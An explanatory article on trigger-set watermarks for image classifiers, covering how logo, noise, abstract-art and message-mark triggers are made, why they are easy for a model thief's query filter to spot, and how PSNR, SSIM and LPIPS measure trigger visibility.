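# Concealment of watermark trigger samples: why logo and noise triggers are easy to spot

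## What is a watermark trigger, and who sees it?

A model watermark is a secret behaviour that the owner of a neural network trains into it to recognise copies later. A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable values, called parameters, and training adjusts these values over many examples until the outputs are mostly correct. The word "watermark" comes from digital media, where a company may insert its logo into a picture to claim copyright. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) explains why owners watermark networks too. Gathering data, labelling it and training the network are expensive, and theft may be impossible to prevent, so the owner wants at least to be able to trace a copy.

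People can obtain or use a model without the owner's permission in several ways. A thief can break into the owner's server or get help from an insider, as Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*. A licensed buyer can resell the model. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEW*, consider someone who downloads a publicly available model, ignores its licence conditions and runs it as a closed service. Someone who never had the file can also send the original model many queries and train a new model on its answers, a method called model extraction.

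However the copy got out, the owner can usually only send it queries and read its answers. Triggers can be checked this way. A trigger sample, or trigger, is an input that the owner has trained the model to answer in a preset way. A watermark's trigger set is all of its triggers with their preset answers. Papers also call triggers "key images" or "key samples". Many call this kind of watermark a backdoor, because attackers use the same technique to plant harmful behaviour in other people's models.

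### From source images to a count of matches

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) is an early statement of the idea, and one of its experiments will serve as a running example. The model sorts small photographs from a standard collection, CIFAR-10, into ten classes such as ship, dog and automobile. Its watermark has 100 triggers. The steps below follow the order Lee and colleagues give for trigger-set schemes in general.

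1. The owner chooses source images. Adi and colleagues took 100 abstract images that had nothing to do with the ten classes.
2. The owner turns the source images into triggers. Abstract images need no further work. Other schemes start from ordinary photographs and add a logo or noise, alter them too slightly for anyone to notice, or leave them as they are.
3. The owner assigns each trigger a preset label. Adi and colleagues drew a class at random for each image, so that one abstract picture became an "automobile".
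4. The owner trains the network on triggers and ordinary photographs together. In the running example the network processed photographs in batches of 100, and the experimenters added two triggers to each batch.
5. Later, the owner sends the triggers to a suspected service and counts how many preset labels come back.

The last step is ownership verification. The owner sends n triggers, x₁ to xₙ, to the suspected model g and compares its outputs with the preset labels t₁ to tₙ. The watermark success rate is the share of triggers for which g(xᵢ) = tᵢ. In the running example, the marked model returned the preset label for all 100 triggers. A model of the same design without the watermark did so for 7, close to the 10 expected from random guessing among ten classes.

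To support a claim, the owner needs only enough matches to rule out luck, not a perfect score. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues, 2026) uses an updated version of the procedure with 50 triggers. With ten classes, 14 matches are enough to keep the risk of a false accusation below one in a thousand.

### Why the exceptions cost so little accuracy

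Adi and colleagues require the marked model to be wrong on at most a small share ε of ordinary inputs, and to depart from the preset label on at most the same share ε of triggers. The owner's two requirements seem to conflict because the preset labels are arbitrary or plainly false. One might expect a network that has to call an abstract painting an automobile to get worse at recognizing automobiles.

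Watermarking hardly changes the model's accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the unmarked model classified 93.42% of test photographs correctly and the marked one 93.81%. The figures were 74.01% and 73.67% on a version with 100 classes, and 66.64% and 66.51% on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images. The marked model was therefore slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10 and slightly less accurate on the other two.

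The usual explanation for how a network can learn triggers and still do its main task is spare capacity. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks on the result. The networks fitted all 50,000 random labels without error, and did the same when random noise replaced the photographs. A network trained on random labels scores about 10% on new photographs, no better than guessing. But when the researchers corrupted only some of the labels, the networks fitted the false ones and still learned the regularities in the rest. A hundred triggers among 50,000 photographs are a very mild case of this, at about 0.2% of the data.

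Learning an arbitrary label takes more repetition than learning a true one. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) fitted curves to the training of recent image networks. They estimated that, with a very large training set, a network must see each example about 10 times to get 95% of labels right when the labels are true, and about 35 times when they are random. In the running example, the network sees each trigger far more often than that. With two triggers added to every 100 photographs, each trigger appears about ten times as often as any one photograph, or roughly 600 times over the 60 passes of training.

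Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, looked for where a network stores such exceptions. They switched off the network's internal units one at a time, most influential first, until its answer for a given image changed. This often took only about five units for a mislabelled image, far fewer than for a correctly labelled one. They also found that when 10% of the labels were wrong, the mislabelled images pushed the parameters about as hard as all the correct ones together, and in nearly the opposite direction. Exceptions therefore compete with the main task, and a watermark probably interferes so little with that task in large part because the trigger set is small.

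Not every kind of classifier can learn trigger samples. Poursiami and colleagues tested a simple classifier that adds up the training examples of each class in a single pass. On average, it returned between 3.0 and 7.7 of the 50 preset labels, which is chance level. Related classifiers that then correct their errors learned nearly all 50 and lost at most 0.58 percentage points of accuracy.

When all the triggers share one added pattern and one label, as with a logo, the network can learn a general rule ("this mark means airplane") instead of a separate exception for each trigger. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) distinguish logo and noise triggers from abstract images on this basis in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*.

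### Why the owner can only send queries

Some watermarks are embedded directly in a model's parameters, and an owner who could read the suspected model's parameters could check for them without triggers. Boenisch calls this kind of access unrealistic in many situations, and Lee and colleagues explain that somebody hiding a stolen model will not hand over its internals short of litigation. *VertMark* (2026), on language models, also assumes that verification often has to go through a service interface that shows only inputs and outputs.

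The owner may receive only the predicted label for each query, without the model's confidence, as in the version of Poursiami and colleagues. The owner may also have many services to check. *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting* (Namba and Sakuma, 2019) concludes that a good watermark should verify ownership with few queries to each service, which makes each lost query matter more.

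### Who sees the query

The adversary in this setting is the operator of the copied model. Each query reaches the operator's machine before the model processes it, and the operator decides what to return. In *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2019) describe a case in which Eve steals Alice's watermarked model and places a detector in front of it. Whenever the detector flags a query as a trigger, the service returns a random label.

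Such a detector is called a query filter, a program in front of a copied model that tries to recognise triggers. If Eve's filter caught all 100 triggers in the running example, Alice would count about 10 matches instead of 100, and the stolen model would look like an innocent one. Eve could also refuse to answer, but repeated refusals might make Alice suspicious, whereas a wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake.

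Namba and Sakuma describe another response, in which the operator repairs the image. Their example is a photograph of a dog with the word "TEST" across it, which the owner has trained the model to classify as a cat. The operator's software recognises the trigger and removes the word. The model then classifies the image as a dog, which doesn't match the owner's label.

Any filter an operator uses to catch triggers will sometimes mistake a customer's ordinary query for one, and that customer then gets a bad answer or none. The share of ordinary queries affected is the filter's false alarm rate, which the operator has to keep low to avoid losing customers.

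The operator sees the image and the model's answer, but not the image's preset label. The operator can only know that "cat" is the wrong answer for a particular picture if someone or something other than the model judges the picture independently.

How well a trigger hides depends on who or what is looking, and three observers need separate treatment.

A person knows what ordinary pictures look like, so they can spot the word "TEST" on an image of a dog without using statistics. But a busy service receives too many queries for anyone to inspect each one as it arrives, so a person is more likely to look through stored queries later or check a few that software has flagged.

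A program built only from ordinary data has no examples of triggers, so it can only measure how far a query lies from the images that the service normally receives. This matches a common assumption about what the adversary knows. *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the adversary knows the model carries a watermark but not what form it takes.

A trigger is harder to hide from a program whose maker knows the watermarking method. Lee and colleagues call this adversary "adaptive". The maker knows how the owner turns source images into triggers, but not which images the owner used or what the finished triggers are. Researchers publish their methods, so an owner would be unwise to assume the adversary doesn't know them. This program may detect a trigger that a person would miss, so "invisible" alone is an incomplete description.

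How easily a trigger is spotted also depends on the other images a service receives. An abstract painting is conspicuous among photographs of ships and frogs, but would be less so at a service whose customers often upload drawings and screenshots.

### Concealment and the other requirements

Concealment is how hard it is for a person or a program to tell triggers from ordinary queries. Papers list several other requirements for a watermark, some with names that are easily confused with concealment. Boenisch includes "secrecy", meaning that nobody should be able to detect that the model has a watermark. Eve may know that her model has one and still be unable to tell which queries are testing for it. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that "fidelity" in picture watermarking means that the mark is imperceptible, while for networks it means that the model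 still does its ordinary job well. A watermark can leave accuracy intact and still have triggers that anybody would notice, as the running example shows.

Robustness is how well the watermark survives changes to the model, such as further training or pruning (deleting parts of the network), and changes to the query, such as compressing or blurring the image. Robustness matters even when the operator treats all queries alike, while concealment matters only when the operator singles out suspected triggers for treatment. Removing "TEST" from the dog image defeats the watermark only if the operator can spot the trigger and the watermark doesn't survive the edit.

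A watermark can be robust without having concealed triggers, or the reverse. Adi and colleagues retrained their marked CIFAR-10 network on a different collection of photographs. With its original output layer restored, the network still gave the preset label for 72 of the 100 triggers, so the watermark was fairly robust even though its triggers were abstract art and easy to spot. Namba and Sakuma tested triggers that were ordinary photographs with false labels. The operator could not pick these out by their appearance, but on some datasets changes to the model removed the watermark unless the owner also trained the network in a special way.

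Forgery resistance is protection against false claims of ownership. Li and colleagues describe a counterfeiter, Oscar, who assembles inputs that Alice's model happens to answer correctly and then claims the model is his. A conspicuous trigger makes this easier because Oscar can copy a logo onto his own pictures. The standard defence works regardless of how the triggers look. Before releasing the model, the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the triggers and labels without revealing them. Oscar arrives later, so any commitment he publishes is dated too late to support his claim.

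Concealment matters after training, since nobody else needs to see the triggers while the owner is training the network. Mei and colleagues contrast this with hostile backdoors, whose makers often have to get their material past somebody else and so must keep it invisible from the start. The owner of a watermark controls the training and can use any images, which may be part of why early designs gave so little thought to how the triggers looked.

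Verification ends that privacy, because the owner has to send the triggers to the operator of the suspected model, who has the most reason to want to recognise them. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), on watermarks for language models, still lists detection and filtering among the weaknesses of fixed triggers, and adds that verification becomes unreliable once triggers leak. An operator who has identified the triggers can block them, or retrain the model on them until the preset answers disappear. Adi and colleagues suggest training several trigger sets into the model and using a fresh one for each public test. The number of sets is limited, though, because too many exceptions reduce the network's ordinary accuracy.

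## Why do logo and noise triggers stand out?

In 2018 three research groups published trigger designs that later papers often use for comparison. *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, by Zhang, Gu and colleagues, proposed adding a word or noise to photographs, or using images from outside the model's task. *Watermarking Deep Neural Networks for Embedded Systems*, by Guo and Potkonjak, trained a model to respond to inputs that carry the owner's signature. Adi and colleagues used the abstract art from the running example. These triggers differ from the model's ordinary inputs, and Lee and colleagues describe the difference as intentional. The difference helps a network learn to treat the triggers as a separate case, but it also helps an observer notice them.

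### Making the triggers

The IBM patent *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which covers the first paper's methods, explains logo triggers with photographs of automobiles. The owner takes some of these from the training data, adds the word "TEST" to each, and changes the label from "automobile" to "airplane". Because the training data also contain unaltered automobiles with their correct labels, only the word distinguishes the automobiles that the network should label "airplane". In the version that Shafieinejad and colleagues describe, the text and its position are the same in every trigger.

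The owner can make the logo solid or partly transparent. *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking* (Guo and Potkonjak, 2019) describes this step as a blend. Each trigger pixel in the logo area is (1 − α)x + αp, where x is the photograph's pixel and p is the logo's. The photograph is unchanged at α = 0, and the logo is solid at α = 1.

For a noise trigger, the owner adds Gaussian noise to a photograph, changing each pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve, so that most changes are small and a few are large. Gu and colleagues again use "airplane" as the preset label. They expect the network either to memorise one specific noise pattern or to generalise and give the preset label to any noise of the same kind. Shafieinejad and colleagues describe the first version, in which every trigger has the same pattern.

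Unrelated-image triggers are unedited pictures from outside the model's task. For a model that recognises food, Gu and colleagues suggest pictures of handwriting. In another example, the network learns to label a handwritten "1" as an airplane. Adi and colleagues use abstract paintings, each with its own randomly chosen label.

Guo and Potkonjak's signature is a string of bits, which the owner writes into a photograph by raising or lowering the colour values of selected pixels. Other papers call it a message mark. The trigger is x + p, where x is the photograph and the pattern p is zero for most pixels. In the 2019 version for CIFAR-10, the pattern alters 64 of the 1,024 pixels and carries 128 bits.

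Researchers disagree about whether a person can see this mark. Guo and Potkonjak write that they chose the pixel changes in their 2018 version to be imperceptible, but Li and colleagues count it among the older triggers they call "visible and striking". The owner can set the size of the changes, so the two groups may have looked at marks of different strength.

### Why owners wanted a strong pattern

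An owner can add a logo or signature to any photograph and so make as many triggers as needed. The pattern can also identify the owner. Guo and Potkonjak point out that a fixed collection, such as 100 abstract images, has no obvious connection to its owner, and that its limited size weakens the proof of ownership.

New triggers are useful only if the network responds to the pattern on photographs that were not in its training data. Guo and Potkonjak tested this in 2019 by building all their triggers from photographs they had kept out of training. On CIFAR-10, the marked networks returned the preset label for 93.67% of triggers with the signature and 93.49% of triggers with a logo. They classified ordinary photographs about equally well, with accuracies of 93.49% and 93.76%. An unmarked network gave the preset label for 1.08% and 1.27% of the triggers.

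The low rate for unmarked networks matters because small differences multiply over a set of queries. Suppose an owner sends 20 triggers and requires at least 15 matches. If an unmarked model is half as likely to match each trigger by accident, the chance of 15 matches falls by a factor of roughly 2¹⁵, or 33,000. Guo and Potkonjak put the exact reduction at more than 25,000 times.

Lee and colleagues compared all five kinds of trigger on the same datasets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the strong patterns reduced the model's accuracy only slightly. The accuracy columns give the change on ordinary images, in percentage points, relative to an unmarked model.

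| Trigger | Success rate, CIFAR-10 | Success rate, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy change, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy change, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added word ("content") | 100% | 100% | +0.12 | −0.66 |
| Added noise | 100% | 100% | +0.23 | +0.40 |
| Unrelated image | 100% | 100% | −0.06 | +0.14 |
| Message mark | 99.64% | 94.79% | −0.55 | −1.52 |
| Abstract art | 100% | 100% | −0.04 | +0.09 |

Only the message mark scored below 100%, and it also reduced accuracy the most. On TinyImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, it reduced accuracy by 3.94 points, while none of the other four triggers reduced it by more than 0.74. This fits the idea that a network has more trouble learning small, scattered changes than a word or a layer of noise. Labels may also matter. Lee and colleagues gave all their noise triggers one label, did the same for their unrelated images, and think this helped the network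 generalise. But their word and abstract triggers had varying labels and still scored 100%, so varying labels alone cannot explain the message mark's lower score.

The designers wanted to stop a thief who has the model from reconstructing the trigger. Gu and colleagues write that watermarks should preferably be stealthy, and explain that there should be too many possible watermarks for an attacker to work out the right one, even if the attacker knows the method. They recommend noise partly because someone who recovered the pattern from the model would have difficulty telling it from meaningless noise. Neither property protects the trigger once the owner sends it to the thief's own server.

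### What gives each kind away

A logo stands out because it is unrelated to the scene. In a photograph of a car, most sharp edges follow the outline of the car, its windows or the road, but the edges of a printed word cut across whatever is behind them. People also read short words without trying. On a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 photograph, the word "TEST" would be 15 pixels long, nearly half the width of the image, even if its letters were three pixels wide with one-pixel gaps.

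A single image with writing on it might not arouse suspicion, since many ordinary pictures contain captions, date stamps or a photographer's mark. But an operator who looks through stored queries will find the same word in the same place on a series of otherwise unconnected photographs, which is harder to explain. When the triggers share a label, the model's answers are a further clue, because it has classified every car with "TEST" on it as an airplane and the other cars correctly.

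Noise is easiest to see where the photograph has little detail. In a clear sky, neighbouring pixels may differ by only one or two steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. If the owner adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 steps, the difference between neighbours has a standard deviation of about 28 steps (20 × √2), and the smooth sky becomes speckled. The same noise is much less noticeable on grass or fur, where neighbouring pixels already differ a lot. Photographs taken in dim light can also be grainy, so noise alone doesn't prove that an image is a trigger. But a fixed noise trigger has the same speckles in every image, unlike camera grain, which differs from one photograph to the next.

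An unrelated image can look out of place even when nothing has been added to it. For example, a handwritten "1" is odd input for a food recognition service, and anyone who knows what the service is for can see the mismatch. Abstract paintings stand out for the same reason, even though they share no pattern. If the owner draws all the unrelated images from one class, such as handwritten 1s, the operator can also see that they belong together.

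The message mark is the least obvious of the five when its pixel changes are small. But in their 2019 version, Guo and Potkonjak changed colour values by 100 steps out of 255, which produces plainly discoloured dots.

### What is easy to learn is easy to notice

Guo and Potkonjak moved from faint to strong marks because the owner's aims conflict. They found that larger pixel changes made the watermark more durable, while their faint 2018 mark mostly disappeared under further training. But a prominent pattern can also cause networks without a watermark to give wrong answers, which may match the preset ones by chance.

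They kept the strong changes and searched for better places to put them. The search program started with random patterns, combined them into new ones, and kept those that least disturbed an unmarked network. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this raised the unmarked network's accuracy on the altered images from as low as 83.30% to 99.27%. The selected pixels moved towards the edges of the image, away from the object in the middle. This also made the object easier for a person to recognise, but the pixels were no fainter and appeared in the same positions in every trigger.

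Guo and Potkonjak argue that these marks last because the altered images are so different from normal inputs. In their view, this difference keeps the network's ability to recognise the pattern largely separate from its ability to recognise objects, and further training on ordinary photographs does little to disturb it. If they are right, the difference that makes the trigger look abnormal also helps the owner by making the mark last.

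*Hidden in the Noise* (Lee, Shim and colleagues, December 2025) tested a noise watermark at different levels of visibility on photographs of 96 by 96 pixels in ten classes. A secret seed number determined which pixels to change, so every trigger had the same pattern. The new colour of each selected pixel was ε × (original colour) + (1 − ε) × white. At ε = 1 the photograph would be unchanged, and lower values made the dots whiter.

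As the researchers lowered ε, the watermark success rate rose to 99.98%, while image quality, measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio, steadily fell. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same down to ε = 0.7, then dropped slightly. They chose 0.7 as the best compromise, so the 99.98% rate came from a more visible pattern than the one they recommend. In a separate test, they varied the number of randomly coloured dots added to each image. More dots raised the success rate but lowered image quality, and even the smallest number left visible damage. The training and evaluation images came from the same pool of 5,000, so the percentages may be too high for new photographs. Guo and Potkonjak found an effect in the same direction six years earlier.

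If a faint pattern appears often enough in training, a network can learn it even when people can't see it, as the 2018 message mark shows. But a bold pattern is the easier way to get a high success rate.

### Copying a logo

Oscar, the counterfeiter from the previous section, could copy a logo from any of Alice's queries that he intercepts. To test whether such copies would work, Li and colleagues added the "TEST" logo to other images and sent them to the watermarked model, which returned the preset label more than 91% of the time on average. They made the copies themselves, so the result applies to a forger who reproduces the logo well. It is reasonable to assume that Oscar could, since an intercepted trigger shows the logo's size, colour and position.

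This result is expected from a watermark that works as designed. Guo and Potkonjak's marked network recognised a logo on about 93% of new photographs, and it cannot distinguish a logo added by the owner from one added by somebody else. Anybody who sees the pattern can therefore make unlimited new triggers from it, just as the owner can.

Noise may be even easier to forge if the network has generalised as Gu and colleagues describe, because Oscar could then use any Gaussian noise of similar strength to the owner's. If the network has memorised the owner's exact pattern, he has to recover that pattern from the images he intercepts.

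Abstract art triggers are harder to copy in this way. Adi and colleagues picked the images and labels at random, so seeing some of the triggers reveals nothing about the others. Li and colleagues object that the supply of abstract images is endless and that Oscar could generate his own with a script. That is a different attack, because he would have to search for images that happen to produce the answers he wants, whereas with a logo he already knows what to add.

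Lee and colleagues think that a court could settle most such disputes without examining the triggers. A judge could ask both parties for a working version of the model that has no watermark. The real owner can supply the version from before they added the watermark, but a thief who only had the marked model cannot. This test fails if the thief first removes the owner's watermark.

Hiding the triggers would stop Oscar from copying them by eye, but it would not rule out forgery. Lee and colleagues also tested a forger who never sees the owner's triggers and makes tiny changes to ordinary images until the model gives the desired answers. They tried this on a CIFAR-10 model watermarked with logo triggers, after copying it in a way that removed most of the watermark. The model gave the forged images the chosen labels every time, and the changes were almost too small to see.

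## How is the visible change to an image measured?

Papers on hidden triggers usually support the claim that the triggers are invisible with a score that reduces the difference between each trigger and its source photograph to a single number. The three most common scores are PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

### Mean squared error and PSNR

PSNR builds on a simpler quantity, the mean squared error (MSE). For each pixel, subtract the altered value yᵢ from the original value xᵢ and square the result, then average over all N values:

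MSE = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

In a colour image, each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and N is the total number of these values. They normally run from 0 to 255. Because the changes are squared, one value that changes by 100 levels adds as much to the total as 10,000 values that change by one level each.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, puts this error on a decibel scale:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

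A higher PSNR means less change, and two identical images have an infinite PSNR. Some papers use pixel values from 0 to 1, so the 255² in the formula becomes 1, as in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026).

PSNR is easier to picture when converted from decibels to the typical change per pixel between a trigger and its original (strictly, the root of the mean squared error), which is 255 / 10^(PSNR/20). On a scale of 0 to 255, this change is about 26 levels at 20 dB, 8 at 30 dB, and 1.8 at 43 dB.

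Suppose an owner puts a solid emblem, five pixels by six, in one corner of a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 photograph. The emblem makes 30 pixels 100 levels brighter and leaves the other 994 unchanged. The mean squared error is 30 × 100² / 1,024, or about 293, and the PSNR is about 23.5 dB.

If the owner instead adds random noise with a standard deviation of 17.1 levels to the same photograph, the mean squared error is 17.1², again about 293, so the PSNR is the same. But the first image is a clean photograph with a bright block in the corner, while the second has speckles all over. Brightening every pixel by 17 levels would also give about 23.5 dB, and many people wouldn't notice that change without the original beside it.

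PSNR depends only on how large the changes are, not where they are. If the owner scattered the emblem's 30 pixels at random, the emblem would be unrecognisable, but the score would stay the same. Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pixel Seal* that mean squared error also treats smooth and textured areas alike, while people notice flaws more easily in smooth ones.

The score also depends on the size of the picture. On a 96 by 96 photograph, the same 30-pixel emblem would score 33 dB instead of 23.5, because the formula averages the same total error over nine times as many pixels. The emblem would take up less of the picture, but it would be just as easy to see at the same magnification.

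PSNR is more useful as a measure of how strong an added signal is. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* scaled every watermark to a PSNR of 42 dB before comparing how well each could be recovered, so that no method gained an advantage from making larger changes.

### SSIM

The structural similarity index, SSIM, dates from 2004 and compares patterns as well as pixel values. It looks at both images through a small window, often 11 by 11 pixels, which slides across the picture. At each position it uses the average brightness in each image (μₓ and μᵧ), the variances (σₓ² and σᵧ²) and the covariance σₓᵧ, which shows whether the two images get lighter and darker in the same places:

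SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

The terms with C₁ compare brightness, and those with C₂ compare contrast and structure. The constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for values up to 255, keep the fraction stable in dark or flat areas. The reported score is the average over all window positions, and a score of 1 means the images are identical.

SSIM reflects the visibility of noise better than PSNR does. The noise in the example adds about 293 to the variance of the altered image and, on average, leaves the covariance unchanged. The contrast and structure part of the formula is then about 0.92 in a patch of fur with a variance of 1,600 and about 0.18 in a patch of nearly flat sky with a variance of 4, where the noise is easier to see. The uniform brightening also lowers SSIM only slightly, to about 0.99 in an area of medium brightness.

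Structural similarity (SSIM) is a poor measure of how visible the emblem is. It averages the scores of 11 by 11 windows, and only 30 of the 484 possible windows on a 32 by 32 image include any part of an emblem in the corner. The other 454 are identical in both images and score exactly 1, so the average would be 0.94 even if all 30 affected windows scored zero. The same emblem in the middle of the image would overlap 240 windows and could lower the average much more, although it would be no easier to recognise.

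### LPIPS

LPIPS, introduced in 2018, compares the two images as a neural network processes them. Both images go through a network that has already learned to recognise objects. At each chosen layer l, the network produces a grid of H by W positions with a list of numbers, called features, at each position. LPIPS scales each list to the same length, subtracts one image's list from the other's, weights the differences and squares them:

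LPIPS = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (x̂ₗ − ŷₗ)‖²

The inner sum runs over the positions in the grid, and the outer one over the layers. The weights wₗ come from experiments in which people judged which of two altered image patches looked more like an original. A result of zero means no difference between the images.

LPIPS compares features instead of single pixels, so it responds to changes in texture and shape. *MT-Mark* (2025) describes LPIPS as very good at measuring these changes but less suited to colour shifts, so it adds a fourth score that models human colour vision. LPIPS also averages over the picture, so a small mark in one corner has a limited effect on the score.

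### How different triggers score

*ComMark* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used all three scores to compare seven kinds of trigger on four datasets: traffic signs, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and faces. Its own triggers are photographs that have lost a little fine detail through compression. The hidden-logo triggers follow Li, Hu and colleagues, who trained a network to blend a logo into a photograph so that people can't see it. Each cell gives PSNR in decibels, then SSIM, then LPIPS.

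| Trigger | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added word ("TEST") | 22.4 / 0.970 / 0.077 | 26.5 / 0.990 / 0.042 | 23.4 / 0.986 / 0.058 | 25.5 / 0.984 / 0.029 |
| Added noise | 20.4 / 0.374 / 0.448 | 23.7 / 0.610 / 0.440 | 23.9 / 0.593 / 0.405 | 20.4 / 0.365 / 0.384 |
| Abstract art | 9.9 / 0.073 / 0.709 | 10.9 / 0.022 / 0.614 | 10.8 / 0.064 / 0.711 | 10.3 / 0.033 / 0.742 |
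| Two photographs joined | 8.2 / 0.132 / 0.230 | 8.7 / 0.074 / 0.617 | 10.0 / 0.044 / 0.657 | 9.3 / 0.137 / 0.543 |
| Hidden logo | 31.2 / 0.990 / 0.009 | 36.7 / 0.996 / 0.008 | 23.9 / 0.941 / 0.129 | 33.2 / 0.989 / 0.012 |
| Compressed photograph (ComMark) | 43.2 / 0.998 / 0.001 | 42.9 / 0.998 / 0.001 | 42.8 / 0.996 / 0.001 | 43.0 / 0.999 / 0.001 |
| Unaltered photograph | infinite / 1 / 0 | infinite / 1 / 0 | infinite / 1 / 0 | infinite / 1 / 0 |

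On CIFAR-10, the added word and the noise are less than 3 dB apart, but the word has an SSIM of 0.99 and the noise 0.61. The word scores almost as high as the hidden logo and the compressed photograph, which are both meant to be invisible, even though anyone can read "TEST" on a picture. A near-perfect SSIM therefore shows only that most of the picture is intact, and is no evidence that a trigger is hard to see.

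LPIPS separates the word from the invisible triggers more clearly. On CIFAR-10, the word scores about five times as high as the hidden logo and more than forty times as high as the compressed photograph. But the noise scores ten times as high as the word, which probably overstates how much more conspicuous the noise is.

On CIFAR-100, the hidden logo changed the image more than the readable word did, as measured by both SSIM and LPIPS, even though a network had learned to hide the logo. The two triggers had nearly the same PSNR. At 23.9 dB, the typical change is about 16 levels, so the hiding may have failed on that dataset. We can't tell from these scores alone whether a person would have noticed the change.

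The compressed photographs score well on every dataset. Yang and colleagues also show that the differences from the originals are imperceptible even when tripled. A picture of the differences is better evidence than an average because it would reveal a mark in one corner.

### What the scores leave out

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all need the original image. The owner has it, but the operator of a copied model receives only the query. The scores therefore measure how much the owner changed an image, while the operator looks for images that seem out of place. A trigger can score poorly on these metrics without looking out of place.

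A slight rotation, for example, moves almost every pixel and so produces a poor PSNR, but the result looks like an ordinary photograph taken with a tilted camera. Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) found in *WARP*, a benchmark for invisible image watermarks, that scores such as SSIM do not capture image quality well after rotation or cropping. They added "no-reference" scores, which rate an image without comparing it to an original. This is closer to the operator's position, but these scores measure technical or aesthetic quality, and a high-quality image can still have a logo on it.

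PSNR scores mean very little for unrelated images. An abstract painting has no original photograph, so it has to be compared with some other picture. Its score of 10 or 11 dB is about what two unrelated photographs would get. If the pixels in each photograph have the same average and a standard deviation of 60 levels, the mean squared error is 2 × 60², or 7,200, and the PSNR is 9.6 dB. Two photographs of different ships would score about as badly as the painting, yet neither would be unusual among the images sent to a service that classifies ships. The painting is conspicuous because of its subject, which PSNR doesn't measure.

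An unaltered photograph used as a trigger gets a perfect score by definition, whatever preset label the owner has given it. If the owner labels a picture of a frog "truck", for example, the pixels don't change. Every unedited image gets the same score, so the score can't distinguish a good choice of trigger from a bad one.

Averaging over many triggers can also mislead. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured images from 20 published attacks on image classifiers. For the FGSM attack, the average mean squared error was 59.2 and the average PSNR was 30.4 dB. For Smoothfool, they were 65.3 and 34.4 dB. FGSM's changes were therefore smaller than Smoothfool's by average mean squared error but larger by average PSNR.

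An owner who reports only the average PSNR may be hiding a few triggers that are easy to spot, because some images can change much more than others. Suppose one trigger has a PSNR of 50 dB and another 20 dB. Their average PSNR is 35 dB, which looks acceptable, but the PSNR of their average squared error is only 23 dB. A single unaltered photograph in a trigger set would make the average PSNR infinite.

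### When the scores disagree with each other and with the eye

Most recent evidence on these disagreements comes from work on invisible image watermarks, which are meant to hide a message in a picture without spoiling it. The images are often much larger than those in trigger experiments, but researchers use the same scores.

Souček and colleagues at Meta compared nine such watermarks on 1,000 AI-generated images of 1,280 by 1,280 pixels. Along with the usual scores, they report how noticeable the change would be to people, as predicted by a model they trained on their own viewer studies. A value of 1 means 75% of observers would notice the difference between the marked image and the original. Five of the nine watermarks show the problem.

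| Watermark | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | Predicted visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Seal 0.0 | 53.7 | 0.9989 | 0.0039 | 1.07 |
| TrustMark-P | 49.0 | 0.9908 | 0.0018 | 0.19 |
| InvisMark | 46.6 | 0.9823 | 0.0020 | 0.26 |
| MBRS | 46.3 | 0.9928 | 0.0049 | 1.59 |
| TrustMark-Q | 43.3 | 0.9886 | 0.0022 | 1.66 |

Video Seal 0.0 had the best PSNR and SSIM of all nine, but it leaves small, very visible flaws. Its PSNR of 53.7 dB corresponds to a typical change of only half a level, but an image with that PSNR can still contain a visible mark. If only a 40 by 40 block changed, by about 17 levels, an image of that size would still have a PSNR of about 53.7 dB.

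InvisMark and MBRS have almost equal PSNR, and MBRS has better SSIM, yet the model predicts that people would notice MBRS far more often. LPIPS ranks those two in the same order as the model but hardly distinguishes InvisMark from TrustMark-Q, whose predicted visibility is six times as high. These predictions are estimates from the developers of a competing watermark. But the flaws in Video Seal 0.0 are also visible in the sample images, so at least its disagreement with the metrics does not depend on the model.

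*Beyond Bit Matching* (Nurlanov, Weißberg and Bernard, 2026) later found similar conflicts when it tested watermarks on 1,000 ordinary photographs. VINE and MaskWM had nearly the same PSNR (37.0 and 36.4 dB), but their LPIPS scores were 0.017 and 0.146. MBRS had a much better PSNR than VINE (43.1 dB) but a worse LPIPS (0.029). An owner could call their method the least visible by choosing whichever score favoured it.

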